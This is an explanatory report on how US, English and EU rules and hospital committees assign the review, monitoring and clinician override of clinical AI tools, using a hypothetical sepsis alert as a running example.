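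Older California laws provide some of the missing protection. Section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code bars health facilities from retaliating against employees and medical staff who complain about the quality of care. If a facility punishes someone within 120 days of a complaint it knew about, the law presumes retaliation unless the facility rebuts that presumption. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of law or refuse to take part in one.

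These laws protect people who raise a concern, and overriding a tool does not always count as raising one. A nurse who tells her supervisor that the protocol will fill a dialysis patient's lungs with fluid, and files an incident report, has a good claim to protection. A nurse who presses "dismiss" without telling anyone has a much weaker claim, even if her clinical judgment was just as good. Clinicians who reject an output under pressure should therefore put the safety concern in writing as soon as the patient is stable.

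Licensing law can support a clinician who refuses to follow a tool. Under California's nursing regulations, registered nurses should act as their patients' advocates, including by trying to change decisions that go against the patients' interests. This gives nurses a professional reason to refuse a harmful step, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep their jobs. The state nursing board can also discipline nurses for carelessly overriding a tool or for carrying out an instruction they should have known was dangerous.

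A hospital can supply the missing protection through its own policy. The policy could state that no clinician will be disciplined merely for overriding or following a tool, that the usual standard of care applies to both decisions, and that a clinician from outside the unit will hear any complaint of retaliation. Unions could negotiate the same terms into a collective agreement, which would make them enforceable without a new statute.

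### Comparable laws in other states

Washington and Utah have measures that protect professional judgment in insurance decisions. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* reports that Washington's SB 5395 stops health insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care during prior authorisation, and requires a qualified health professional to make any final adverse decision. Utah's SB 319 requires professionals who review coverage to use independent medical judgment. As Paubox describes them, neither measure would protect a hospital nurse who overrides a sepsis alert.

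## Fitting the measures into a hospital's existing clinical governance

A policy on overrides protects patients only if a committee adopts it and managers follow it. Review schedules and statements of intended use also need someone to approve them and act on what the reviews find. Hospitals already have bodies that buy equipment, approve drugs, investigate harm and set rules for clinical staff, and these bodies can handle most of the approval and follow-up.

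### Which body can take on each safeguard

| Safeguard | Existing body or process | Its job for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | Purchasing department, and a committee modelled on the one that approves drugs | Withhold payment until the documentation arrives; approve the alert for named wards and patients |
| Safety and equity reviews | Quality and safety committee | Receive the results and decide whether to continue, retune, restrict or suspend |
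| Reports of harm | Incident reporting system | Identify events in which the alert may have played a part |
| Override and opt-out | Medical staff leadership and nursing leadership | Set the rules and protect staff who follow them |
| Suspension | On-call and downtime procedures | Switch the alert off at any hour and start the fallback checklist |

The override policy needs approval from both physicians and nurses. In most US hospitals, physicians belong to a medical staff with its own bylaws, while nurses follow the hospital's nursing policies. If only the medical staff adopts the policy, a physician can dismiss a sepsis alert, but the nurse on the same ward may still have to start the protocol.

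Incident reporting needs the most adaptation. A nurse who reports that a patient got antibiotics late may not know that a sepsis alert never fired. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out that most AI tools are invisible to them. A tick box for AI on the incident form helps staff report the faults they can see. To help reviewers find missed alerts, the record system could attach the patient's risk scores to every report that mentions sepsis.

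### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee decides which drugs the hospital stocks and can restrict their use, for example by allowing a last-resort antibiotic only with an infection specialist's approval. A hospital can approve the sepsis alert in the same way, only for adults on general wards. If the emergency department wants to use it too, its staff apply again and bring evidence. The committee can also compare a new tool with those the hospital already has, and withdraw any that no longer help.

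The comparison with drugs works less well after approval. An approved drug stays the same, but a vendor can update its software at hundreds of hospitals overnight, so the committee has to approve a particular version and threshold. A drug's effect also depends mainly on the patient's body, while an alert's depends on how often nurses take vital signs and how quickly the laboratory reports. Evidence from another hospital is therefore weaker for software than for drugs. Michigan and Emory, for example, needed very different thresholds for the same Epic model.

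Drug committees can usually read randomised trials, and pharmacists check individual orders. But many machine-learning tools have been tested only on past records when they reach a hospital, and nobody checks what a physician concludes after glancing at a risk score.

Antibiotics offer a useful precedent for dealing with changes in patients. Bacteria become resistant, so a drug that worked five years ago may now fail. Hospital laboratories regularly publish tables showing which antibiotics still work against local bacteria, and drug committees revise their advice. A periodic review similarly checks whether a model still works for the hospital's current patients and whether the advice on using it needs to change.

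### The guidance of September 2025

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on AI (CHAI, 2025). *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements and covers administrative software as well as clinical tools.

| Element | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Set up a formal structure, led by someone with technical expertise, that keeps the hospital's board informed |
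| Privacy and transparency | Protect patient data; tell patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care; obtain consent where relevant |
| Data security and use | Encrypt data, restrict access and limit what vendors may do with exported data |
| Quality monitoring | Check tools regularly after launch, according to risk |
| Voluntary, blinded reporting | Share safety events with an independent organisation without revealing the hospital's identity |
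| Risk and bias assessment | Look for risks and biases before launch and during use |
| Education and training | Train users on each tool and its limits; teach staff where to find documentation and policies |

Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it for its intended use, and whether the vendor will validate or tune it on a sample that resembles local patients. After launch, the frequency of checks should depend on how close the tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it fails, so a sepsis alert needs more frequent checks than scheduling software. During contract negotiations, the hospital and vendor should agree on who will monitor the tool. But the guidance sets no minimum frequency for checks, measure of accuracy or threshold for action, so two hospitals could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same results.

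To assess bias, hospitals should find out whether the training data were representative, whether the developer tested for bias, and whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like theirs. The guidance recommends collecting this information with CHAI's model card and continuing to audit after launch, but it does not specify which of the conflicting fairness measures to use. Some of the advice applies only "when possible", which is realistic for a small hospital but could give a large one an excuse not to follow it.

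Hospitals should treat unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and sharp drops in performance after an update as patient safety events, even if nobody is hurt. They record the event in their own incident system and can send de-identified details to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects confidential reports. If the tool is a regulated device, they should also report the event through FDA's system.

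Sharing reports matters because serious faults can be rare at any one hospital. If an update caused one dangerous error in every 5,000 admissions, the hypothetical hospital, with 10,000 admissions a year, would see two a year and might treat them as unrelated. Fifty hospitals of that size would see 100 between them. The organisation collecting the reports needs the tool's name and version to find the pattern, so blinding should hide only the hospital and the patient.

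None of the seven elements gives clinicians a way to override a tool or opt out of it. The guidance favours keeping people involved in decisions, but a hospital could follow all its recommendations and still require nurses to act on every sepsis alert.

### The 2026 playbooks and certification

CHAI (2026) gave more detailed advice in eight playbooks released on 27 May, after workshops with more than 150 people working on health AI. They cover policy, organisational structure, resources, management of a tool over its lifetime, risk assessment, data, vendors and training. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for small health centres, lists clinician override among the subjects of the playbook on managing tools. That playbook also covers incident reporting and retiring a tool, and CHAI suggests setting the criteria for retirement in advance.

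CHAI's risk tool rates features of a product as low, medium or high risk. The sepsis alert would rate as high risk for closeness to patients, because a health professional uses it to make clinical judgments. It would rate as low risk for human oversight, because a nurse or physician always assesses the patient before acting on the alert. A hospital should be careful with the low rating because of automation bias.

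The Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification in the first week of June. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, it covers five areas: governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring; and transparency, education and training. Any health care organisation may apply, even if the Joint Commission does not accredit it.

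Two Joint Commission executives told Healthcare Dive that, in practice, an organisation needs a governance structure, a register of its AI products, a way to track changes to them, protection for its data, and training for each role and use. The organisation decides who sits on its committee and which products the committee must review. One of the executives, William Walders, said the commission had considered prescribing the committee's membership. It dropped the idea because people at small hospitals may hold several roles, and the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler.

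That flexibility makes certification possible for small hospitals but limits what the certificate proves. The Joint Commission does not certify individual products or, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, evaluate whether a particular use is appropriate. A hospital with a poor sepsis alert could therefore earn the certificate if it had a sound process for monitoring its tools. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Its announcement describes oversight, monitoring and training but gives no results for any tool.

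### Duke's ABCDS Oversight

Duke Health in North Carolina reviews its tools through a programme called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. The programme covered 52 algorithms in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. The health system's chief health information officer and a senior data scientist from the medical school co-chair the main committee, which works with three specialist subcommittees whose responsibilities include regulation, evaluation and implementation. The programme has its own director, and Duke Health says a university research institute provides operational support.

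*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes four phases separated by checkpoints. Developers first test a model on past records and then run it silently on current patients. Clinicians then use it in a limited evaluation, and it moves to general use if the results are good enough.

Before clinical use, the team submits a registration form, a fact sheet that clinicians can open, and a record of any changes that could affect how the FDA regulates the tool. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) adds that reviewers may require a research ethics protocol. For a later checkpoint, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) says the team can support its case with a chart review of a small, representative group of patients and a current report on performance, clinical impact and adoption.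 Adoption matters because an unused tool still costs money and may give managers false confidence.

Duke also added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. Joyce and colleagues report that when someone uses the flag, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI programme and the people responsible for the tool join the usual safety investigation. The reviewer records the severity, the cause, the remedy and the potential for harm, including when no harm occurred. Complaints about usability or fairness go into a separate file, and dashboards show leaders which tools and locations have the most problems.

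This arrangement spares staff from learning a second reporting system and includes someone who understands the model in the discussion. It is less clear how well it protects patients. The paper describes Duke's procedures but does not report how many tools they have stopped or how much harm they have prevented, and one of its three authors directs the programme.

### Stanford's FURM assessments

Stanford's programme looks for "fair, useful and reliable AI models", or FURM. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* outlines three stages in which reviewers examine what a tool is for and why the hospital needs it, then how it would fit into staff's work, then what effect it would have.

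Stanford's data science team published its first six assessments in 2024. It had simulated each tool's usefulness, projected the costs and reviewed the ethics. Two tools had moved on to planning and implementation by then, but Stanford had not necessarily rejected the other four.

Simulating a tool's usefulness can reveal problems that an accuracy test misses. The sepsis alert flags about 29 patients a week. If staff can assess only 20 a week, and cannot tell in advance which alerts are correct, they will reach about 208 of the 300 septic patients the alert identifies each year. The hospital could hire staff, raise the threshold or decide that the alert isn't worth installing.

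A separate Stanford audit, which took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months, shows how much work a local test takes. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* compares two models meant to identify patients who should discuss their wishes for future care. Clinicians in primary care, cancer wards and hospital medicine judged which patients qualified, and the auditors checked the models against those judgments. Positive predictive value, the measure clinicians cared about most, was at least 76% in every setting. But Epic's model tended to miss more Hispanic men whose recorded race was "Other".

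*An Acceptance Criteria Framework* criticises FURM for having no standard performance test that a tool must pass. A fixed pass mark would make decisions easier to compare, but the right mark depends on what the tool is used for, so a hospital would have to set one for each tool.

### One AI committee or several existing ones

Hospitals differ in how much they centralise AI governance. Duke has one entry point for all technology proposals and adds oversight when a proposal involves AI, according to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, divisions assess vendors themselves using a shared framework. One of the university's leaders told TechTarget that bias in software that extracts facts from charts is a very different problem from bias in decision support.

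Bryan Health is in between. Joyce and colleagues describe a central workgroup that decides which proposals need a full review. In a full review, five groups, covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality and data, each ask 12 questions, and the workgroup combines the answers into one risk profile. Those 60 questions would be excessive for a vaccination reminder. Bryan was still deciding how to monitor tools after launch.

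Some hospitals can extend an existing committee's work to cover machine-learning tools. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* describes how NYU Langone's decision-support committee keeps an inventory of its alerts and can send the person responsible for each one a link to review how often it fires. Adding machine-learning tools to that inventory would take less effort than starting a separate one.

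A single AI committee can employ a statistician and notice when three departments have the same problem, but it may know little about a condition such as sepsis, and proposals can pile up waiting for its review. The quality committee knows the wards and has authority over them, but its members may not know how to read a calibration chart. A sensible division is for a small central group to keep the inventory, sort proposals by risk and analyse the data, while existing committees make the clinical decisions. The Joint Commission and CHAI also say that AI governance doesn't have to be a standalone team.

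Whoever decides whether a hospital adopts an AI tool must have the power to reject it. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) says that many health systems could do more to block bad decisions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, FMOL Health in Louisiana ended a contract for a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complex than the vendor had said. The power to reject a tool is more important for tools that affect treatment than for billing tools.

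Conflicts of interest make refusal harder. A physician who has spent two years building a model wants it to succeed, and a hospital that has invested in a vendor gains if the product sells. Joyce and colleagues recommend separating the team that installs a tool from the team that oversees it, with no shared members if possible. The Duke-Margolis health policy institute (2024) also advises against making the governance group responsible for AI strategy. Executives with targets for adopting AI should not decide whether a particular tool is safe.

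A rule that keeps everyone with a stake in a model out of its review can exclude the only people who understand the model. The hospital can instead let them present evidence and answer questions, then have them leave before the vote. If everyone qualified has a stake, the hospital can ask a neighbouring hospital to review the evidence.

### The sepsis alert from request to annual decision

The hypothetical hospital could make the chair of its sepsis committee the owner of the sepsis alert and the head of clinical informatics responsible for the software. An analyst from the quality department would check the results, because the other two have reason to want the project to succeed.

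| Date | Step | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Request, describing the problem and the current treatment of sepsis | Chair of the sepsis committee |
| June 2025 | Entry in the inventory and rating as high risk | Head of the central AI group |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Silent test on 10,000 admissions | Quality analyst |
| July 2026 | Contract and vendor's documentation | Head of purchasing |
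| July 2026 | Approval of the statement of intended use | Chair of the quality and safety committee |
| August 2026 | Override policy, training and fallback checklist | Chief nurse and president of the medical staff |
| 1 September 2026 | Launch of version 2.1 | Head of clinical informatics |
| 1 December 2026 | First quarterly count | Quality analyst |
| 1 March 2027 | Full safety and equity review | Chair of the quality and safety committee |
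| September 2027 | Annual decision | Chair of the quality and safety committee, who then informs the board |

A hospital with an urgent need might accept a three-month silent test instead of a year-long one, with a wider margin of error. The hospital needs the vendor's agreement to use the software for the test before committing to buy it.

Suppose the first quarterly count shows nothing unusual. In January, a nurse reports that a patient with sepsis never triggered an alert, and ticks the AI box on the incident form. Investigators find that the patient's blood sample was lost, so the model used old results. The statement of intended use already lists this failure, but nobody on the night shift had read it. The head of clinical informatics adds a "no recent blood result" message beside the risk score, and the owner revises the training. At the March review, the analyst checks whether missing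 results are more common in some patient groups.

By September 2027, the alert has flagged 1,480 patients, including 262 of the hospital's 460 recorded sepsis cases. Sensitivity is 57% and positive predictive value is 18%, both slightly below the silent test but within the hospital's limits. Successful early treatment could explain both drops.

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis tools suggests using a risk ratio, the rate of an outcome with the tool divided by the rate without it. If the hospital had 10,000 admissions in each year, sepsis fell from 5% to 4.6% of admissions, a risk ratio of 0.92. The 95% confidence interval is 0.81 to 1.04, so the drop could be due to chance. Even a clear drop would not prove that the alert caused it.

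The committee also considers the staff time the alerts take. If each alert takes ten minutes of a nurse's time and ten of a physician's, the 1,480 alerts used about 247 nurse hours and 247 physician hours. The sepsis chair presents the results but does not vote. The committee might reasonably renew the alert for one year, on condition that the hospital joins a trial with other hospitals to test whether the alert helps.

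The vendor is offering version 2.2. The hospital can run it silently alongside version 2.1 for a month, during which about 40 patients will have sepsis. That is too few to compare sensitivities precisely, but both versions score the same patients, so reviewers can focus on the charts of patients whom only one version flagged. If the results are acceptable, the committee approves version 2.2 with a new statement of intended use.

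### What to keep confidential

Staff speak more openly about mistakes when their words won't appear in a lawsuit. US law therefore protects many analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider further legal protection so that hospitals share more information about AI failures.

Too much secrecy would also hurt patients. If the hypothetical hospital puts every finding about its sepsis alert into a confidential file, the vendor may not learn about a fault and other hospitals may keep using the same version. The hospital also needs some records it can show regulators, such as evidence of its equity reviews.

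A hospital can keep factual records separate from confidential discussion. Alert logs, software versions and sensitivity by patient group belong in ordinary records that the hospital can share, with patients' identities removed. A nurse's account of why she ignored an alert, and colleagues' opinions of her decision, can stay in the confidential review. Staff should then get a short notice, without names, explaining what went wrong and what has changed.

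Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, question the recommendation to notify patients about AI use and sometimes obtain their consent. Physicians don't ask permission for each device they use, and the guidance leaves hospitals to decide when notice is "appropriate". Hackensack Meridian Health invites patients to ask their care team how AI may support their care. This is easy to offer but helps only patients who think to ask. A hospital could also publish its list of clinical AI tools with a sentence on each tool's purpose, and tell patients directly when a tool's error may have contributed to harm.

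### How many hospitals test and monitor their tools

In a 2023 national survey, 61% of hospitals using AI had tested it for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested it for bias. Palmieri and colleagues cite these figures, which Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025. Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they built their own models, belonged to a health system or had high operating margins, so those that depended most on vendors' claims were the least likely to check them.

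Monitoring after launch was no more common, at 58.1% of hospitals in the 2024 national sample described earlier. These figures rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that checked a single model may count as having tested or monitored, so the share of tools actually checked could be much lower.

*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, an online handbook, cites a 2025 survey by an association of health IT executives and the software company Censinet. In it, 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics and wards. The second figure may understate how many systems track their tools, since a spreadsheet would not count as automated. Still, a committee cannot review a tool it doesn't know about. According to CHAI's slides, which don't name the survey they draw on, fewer than 30% of health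 systems have a formal governance framework. The difference from 84% may mean that many committees meet without written rules.

All the dated figures are from before the playbooks and certification, so they cannot show whether either has improved practice.

### Costs, and what small hospitals can share or buy

Palmieri and colleagues mainly criticize the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance for leaving hospitals to work out the details and cover the cost. Each hospital needs executives who understand AI, a committee, and staff to monitor accuracy and bias. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of these cannot do an independent bias audit.

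The Stanford audit took about 60 hours per model. At that rate, a hospital with 20 learned tools would need roughly 1,200 hours a year to audit them all, or about two-thirds of a full-time job. Fully auditing only the five riskiest and spending two hours on each of the others would take roughly 330 hours a year. Neither estimate includes fixing what the audits find.

Hospitals that do less than the guidance recommends may face legal risk, even though it was not part of the Joint Commission's accreditation requirements when Palmieri and colleagues wrote. Courts can use respected guidance to decide what reasonable care requires, and a physician sued for malpractice could cite it to shift blame to the hospital. Courts may also take limited resources into account, so a small hospital should record which checks it did, which it lacked the resources to do, and why it judged the tool safe enough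 to use.

Palmieri and colleagues also ask why thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. State boards license physicians, so hospitals don't test every physician's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. CHAI proposed private laboratories that would test products for everyone. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that a coalition with many industry members could favour dominant vendors and become an unofficial regulator. That worry is reasonable, and publishing the test methods and results would reduce it. Central testing would remove much of the duplication, but each hospital would still have to check its own threshold, data connections and staffing.

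Some shared help already exists. CHAI offers free templates and, in its slides, encourages health centres to share services with their peers. Hasan (2025), in *Bridging the AI Digital Divide*, describes the Health AI Partnership, a network of more than 22 organisations that gives technical assistance to providers serving poorer patients. Joyce and colleagues point to an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from AI tools and sends each participating organisation its own figures. The registry can also detect trends that no single hospital has enough data to see.

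A small hospital can also buy monitoring from a vendor or consultant. The guidance accepts vendors' dashboards, but a company that monitors its own product has a reason to present the results favourably. The hospital should at least set its own thresholds for action and check a sample of alerts against patients' charts. Several hospitals could jointly pay one analyst to do this. If ten hospitals used the same five tools, the analyst could write one set of methods and spend the rest of the time on local differences.

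Each hospital has to do some of the work on site. It needs a person accountable for the tool, a list of the wards that use it, and someone on every shift who knows how to switch it off and start the paper checklist.

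## How England and the European Union assign these duties

US hospitals largely decide for themselves who assesses a tool's risks and who keeps checking it. England assigns both jobs through two safety standards for health software, which date from 2009. But in a 2025 survey, NHS organisations had no safety documents for most of the software they used. The European Union's AI Act also gives developers and hospitals separate duties, though the main ones for medical devices don't start until August 2028.

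### England's two safety standards

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Both cover clinical decision support, whether or not the software is a medical device. Software that meets the Cures Act's four conditions avoids FDA review in the US, but it would still need a safety assessment before an English hospital used it.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists three duties for manufacturers: managing clinical risks in proportion to the danger, keeping safety documents, and having a clinical safety officer throughout development. Hospitals then assess the risks in their own setting. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, explains that a manufacturer can reuse one assessment for every customer, but each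 hospital needs its own. For the sepsis alert, the hospital knows how often its laboratory loses a blood sample, and the developer knows how the model handles the missing result.

The hazard log lists the ways software could contribute to harm, with the risk and the precautions for each. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, says the log must track each hazard from detection to monitoring and show when entries changed. The safety case is the argument, based on the log and other evidence such as test results, that the software is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place.

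The clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, is responsible for these assessments. The officer usually works for the manufacturer or hospital concerned, so their approval is not an independent check, but it does mean that a named clinician must vouch for the software's safety.

### A hazard-log entry for the sepsis alert

Suppose the hospital is an English NHS trust preparing to launch the alert in September 2026. The NHS usually rates risk from 1 to 5, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. One entry might look like this.

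| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | No alert for a patient with sepsis because the model has no recent blood result |
| Possible causes | Lost sample; nobody took blood; broken laboratory connection |
| Effect on care | Staff feel reassured and start treatment late |
| Possible harm | Organ failure or death |
| Existing controls | Routine vital signs; training that a missing alert does not rule out sepsis |
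| Initial risk, with existing controls | Severity major, likelihood high: 4 |
| Additional controls | Show "no recent blood result" beside the score; use the sepsis checklist until a new result arrives |
| Evidence | Test team disconnects the laboratory feed and confirms that the message appears |
| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood low: 3 |
| Monitoring | Investigate if more than 15% of scores lack a result from the past 24 hours |
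| Owner | Chair of the sepsis committee |
| Status | Open; software version 2.1; updated 20 August 2026 |

In the earlier example, the hospital added this message only after a missed case. With a hazard log, the hospital must choose a precaution and assign someone to maintain it before launch. US hospitals could adopt the format without waiting for a law.

A remaining risk of 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical. The safety officer might therefore ask whether the laboratory could telephone the ward about lost samples. If it could, the hospital should add that step before it accepts the risk.

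The ratings are judgments, and people fill in the columns differently. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), by a consultancy that trains safety officers, reports much confusion over "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in the NHS template. One hospital might count nurses' vital-sign checks when rating the initial risk while another might not, so their ratings would differ even if their wards were identical. The entry above therefore specifies which controls it includes.

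Some hazards are unrelated to the model's accuracy. Oskrochi and colleagues cite QRISK2, a calculator that predicts heart attacks and strokes. Software matched medical codes to the calculator's inputs incorrectly, and clinicians had to review patients who had been wrongly scored over seven years.

### The standards' legal force and their revision

Oskrochi and colleagues call both standards legal requirements. NHS England describes a weaker duty, under which health and care bodies must "have regard to" them. This means the bodies must consider the standards seriously and need a good reason to depart from them.

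Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. On 7 July 2025, the duty to have regard to information standards became a duty to comply with them. A change on 5 February 2026 allowed such duties to also cover IT suppliers. But the current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, and NHS England says the older duty to have regard still applies to them. It expects future revisions to use the new powers.

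The standards are being revised. NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and all of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory. The groups also found gaps, including in AI governance and monitoring after launch, and called for clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. No revised version was known by early December.

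### How much NHS software has a safety case

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. They received figures from 178, covering 14,747 deployments, with a product counted once for each hospital that used it. Among deployments with data on assurance, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had neither. The median organisation had both safety cases for about a quarter of its software. Only 13 organisations said they had both for all of it.

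A hospital without a safety case for a product cannot show that anyone considered its dangers, though the product may still be safe. The counts are also rough, since NHS provider trusts reported from 3 to 1,115 deployments, a range so wide that they must have interpreted the question differently. A trust that lists only the software it has assessed will look more compliant than one with a complete inventory. The survey didn't separate AI from other software, so its results don't show whether hospitals assess AI tools more carefully. It also left out primary care and adult social care, as EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* notes.

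The figures may be low mainly because nobody checks compliance. Oskrochi and colleagues found no central system for monitoring it, and BMJ Group reports that the researchers repeated this criticism in a follow-up analysis in 2026. The workload probably matters too, because 100 hospitals using the same product need 100 separate assessments under DCB0160. According to EMJ, the researchers want a balance between central assessment and local risk management.

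### Current NHS guidance and the national commission

Under NHS guidance, adopters should confirm that the developer complies with DCB0129, do their own risk assessment, and not adopt a product that fails to meet the standards. Many hospitals evidently adopt such products anyway. Some trusts have gone further than the guidance. For example, RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, has added requirements for clinical decision support to its process for writing safety cases.

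The rules for AI may soon change. In September 2025 the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, launched a national commission on AI in health care. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents to such a call are more likely than other people to want change.

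The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. They include continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). This commits the government to act, but hospitals have no new legal duties yet.

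The MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods on real products. This phase will focus on safety after launch, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

### When the EU AI Act treats decision support as high-risk

Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply only to high-risk systems. Software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. EU device law generally requires this for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the sepsis alert would be high-risk. Software in the lowest device class needs no outside assessment, so it isn't high-risk on this ground. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk in their own right, including the triage of emergency patients.

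Device law has a separate route for tools that a hospital builds for its own patients. This route sets conditions but requires no outside assessment, so these tools may not meet the Act's test, and may avoid the duties it triggers, even if they do the same job as a commercial product.

### What developers and hospitals must do under the Act

Article 13 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to supply instructions for use. These state the intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, known risks, and what users need to interpret the output. Where appropriate, they also describe the input data and the system's performance for particular groups of patients. The instructions resemble the source attributes that US record vendors had to supply, but Article 13 also covers standalone products. A hospital would still need its own one-page statement.

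Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system safely. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

Article 26 gives the hospital, as deployer, these duties:

- follow the instructions for use
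- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- suspend use, and tell the developer and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions
- report serious incidents.

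Together, Articles 14 and 26 come closer to creating a power to override than any US federal law does. But that power belongs to the people the hospital assigns to oversight. A hospital in the EU could probably assign oversight to physicians and still make nurses get a physician's approval, as the Sacramento hospital did, as long as a physician was available in time. Neither article bars an employer from punishing a clinician for an override.

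Hospitals can also take on a developer's duties. This could happen if a hospital used a general-purpose chatbot to recommend treatment, because the new purpose might make the system high-risk. Under amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original developer would then have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and provide technical access. The developer can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, which gives chatbot companies a reason to include that restriction in their terms.

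### Application dates and older tools

The amendments, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

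Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since the July amendments they no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

If a developer sells the first copy of a device before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, provided the design does not change significantly. Hospitals that use the model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities, a category that may include many public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

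This exemption could discourage developers from repairing their systems. Suppose the sepsis alert starts to miss more cases in 2029 because the patient population has changed. Retraining it might count as a significant change in design and bring the developer under the full Act, while leaving it unchanged would not. Regulators could reduce the problem by stating in advance which safety repairs developers can make without losing the exemption.

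### Overlap with medical device law

Medical device law already requires manufacturers to state a device's intended purpose, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds requirements on matters such as training data and human oversight. One outside body can assess a device against both laws, and a manufacturer can include the AI requirements in its existing quality system.

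Some legislators and device makers wanted medical devices to follow device law alone. Negotiators rejected that approach in the July amendments, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar proposal that the European Commission had made on 16 December 2025 as part of a separate reform of device law. Adopting that proposal would remove most of the Act's direct requirements for these products.

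European Union law also allows smaller cuts to these duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law protects people at least as well as the Act, so that developers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. It can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include instructions for use and human oversight. Hospitals' own duties would stay because they are in Article 26, which the Commission cannot limit in this way.

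Incident reporting is also divided. If a faulty alert injures a patient, the report goes through the device-safety system. The AI Act limits its separate reports for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A hospital that finds its alert missing more cases in one ethnic group might need to report through both.

### England, the EU and the US compared

The EU column describes the position once the high-risk duties apply.

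| | England | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write down intended use | Manufacturer, and the hospital for its own deployment | Developer, in the instructions for use | Makers of regulated devices; record vendors until HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026; in California, developers of tools with a foreseeable risk of bias |
| Who must review, and how often | Manufacturer and hospital, during use and after changes or incidents; no fixed interval | Developer and hospital, during use; no fixed interval | Hospitals make continuing efforts to find and reduce discrimination under Section 1557; no general duty to review safety at fixed intervals |
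| Whether a clinician may decline | The standards give no general right | Yes, for people assigned to oversight | No federal right; California requires reasonable steps to preserve clinical judgment |
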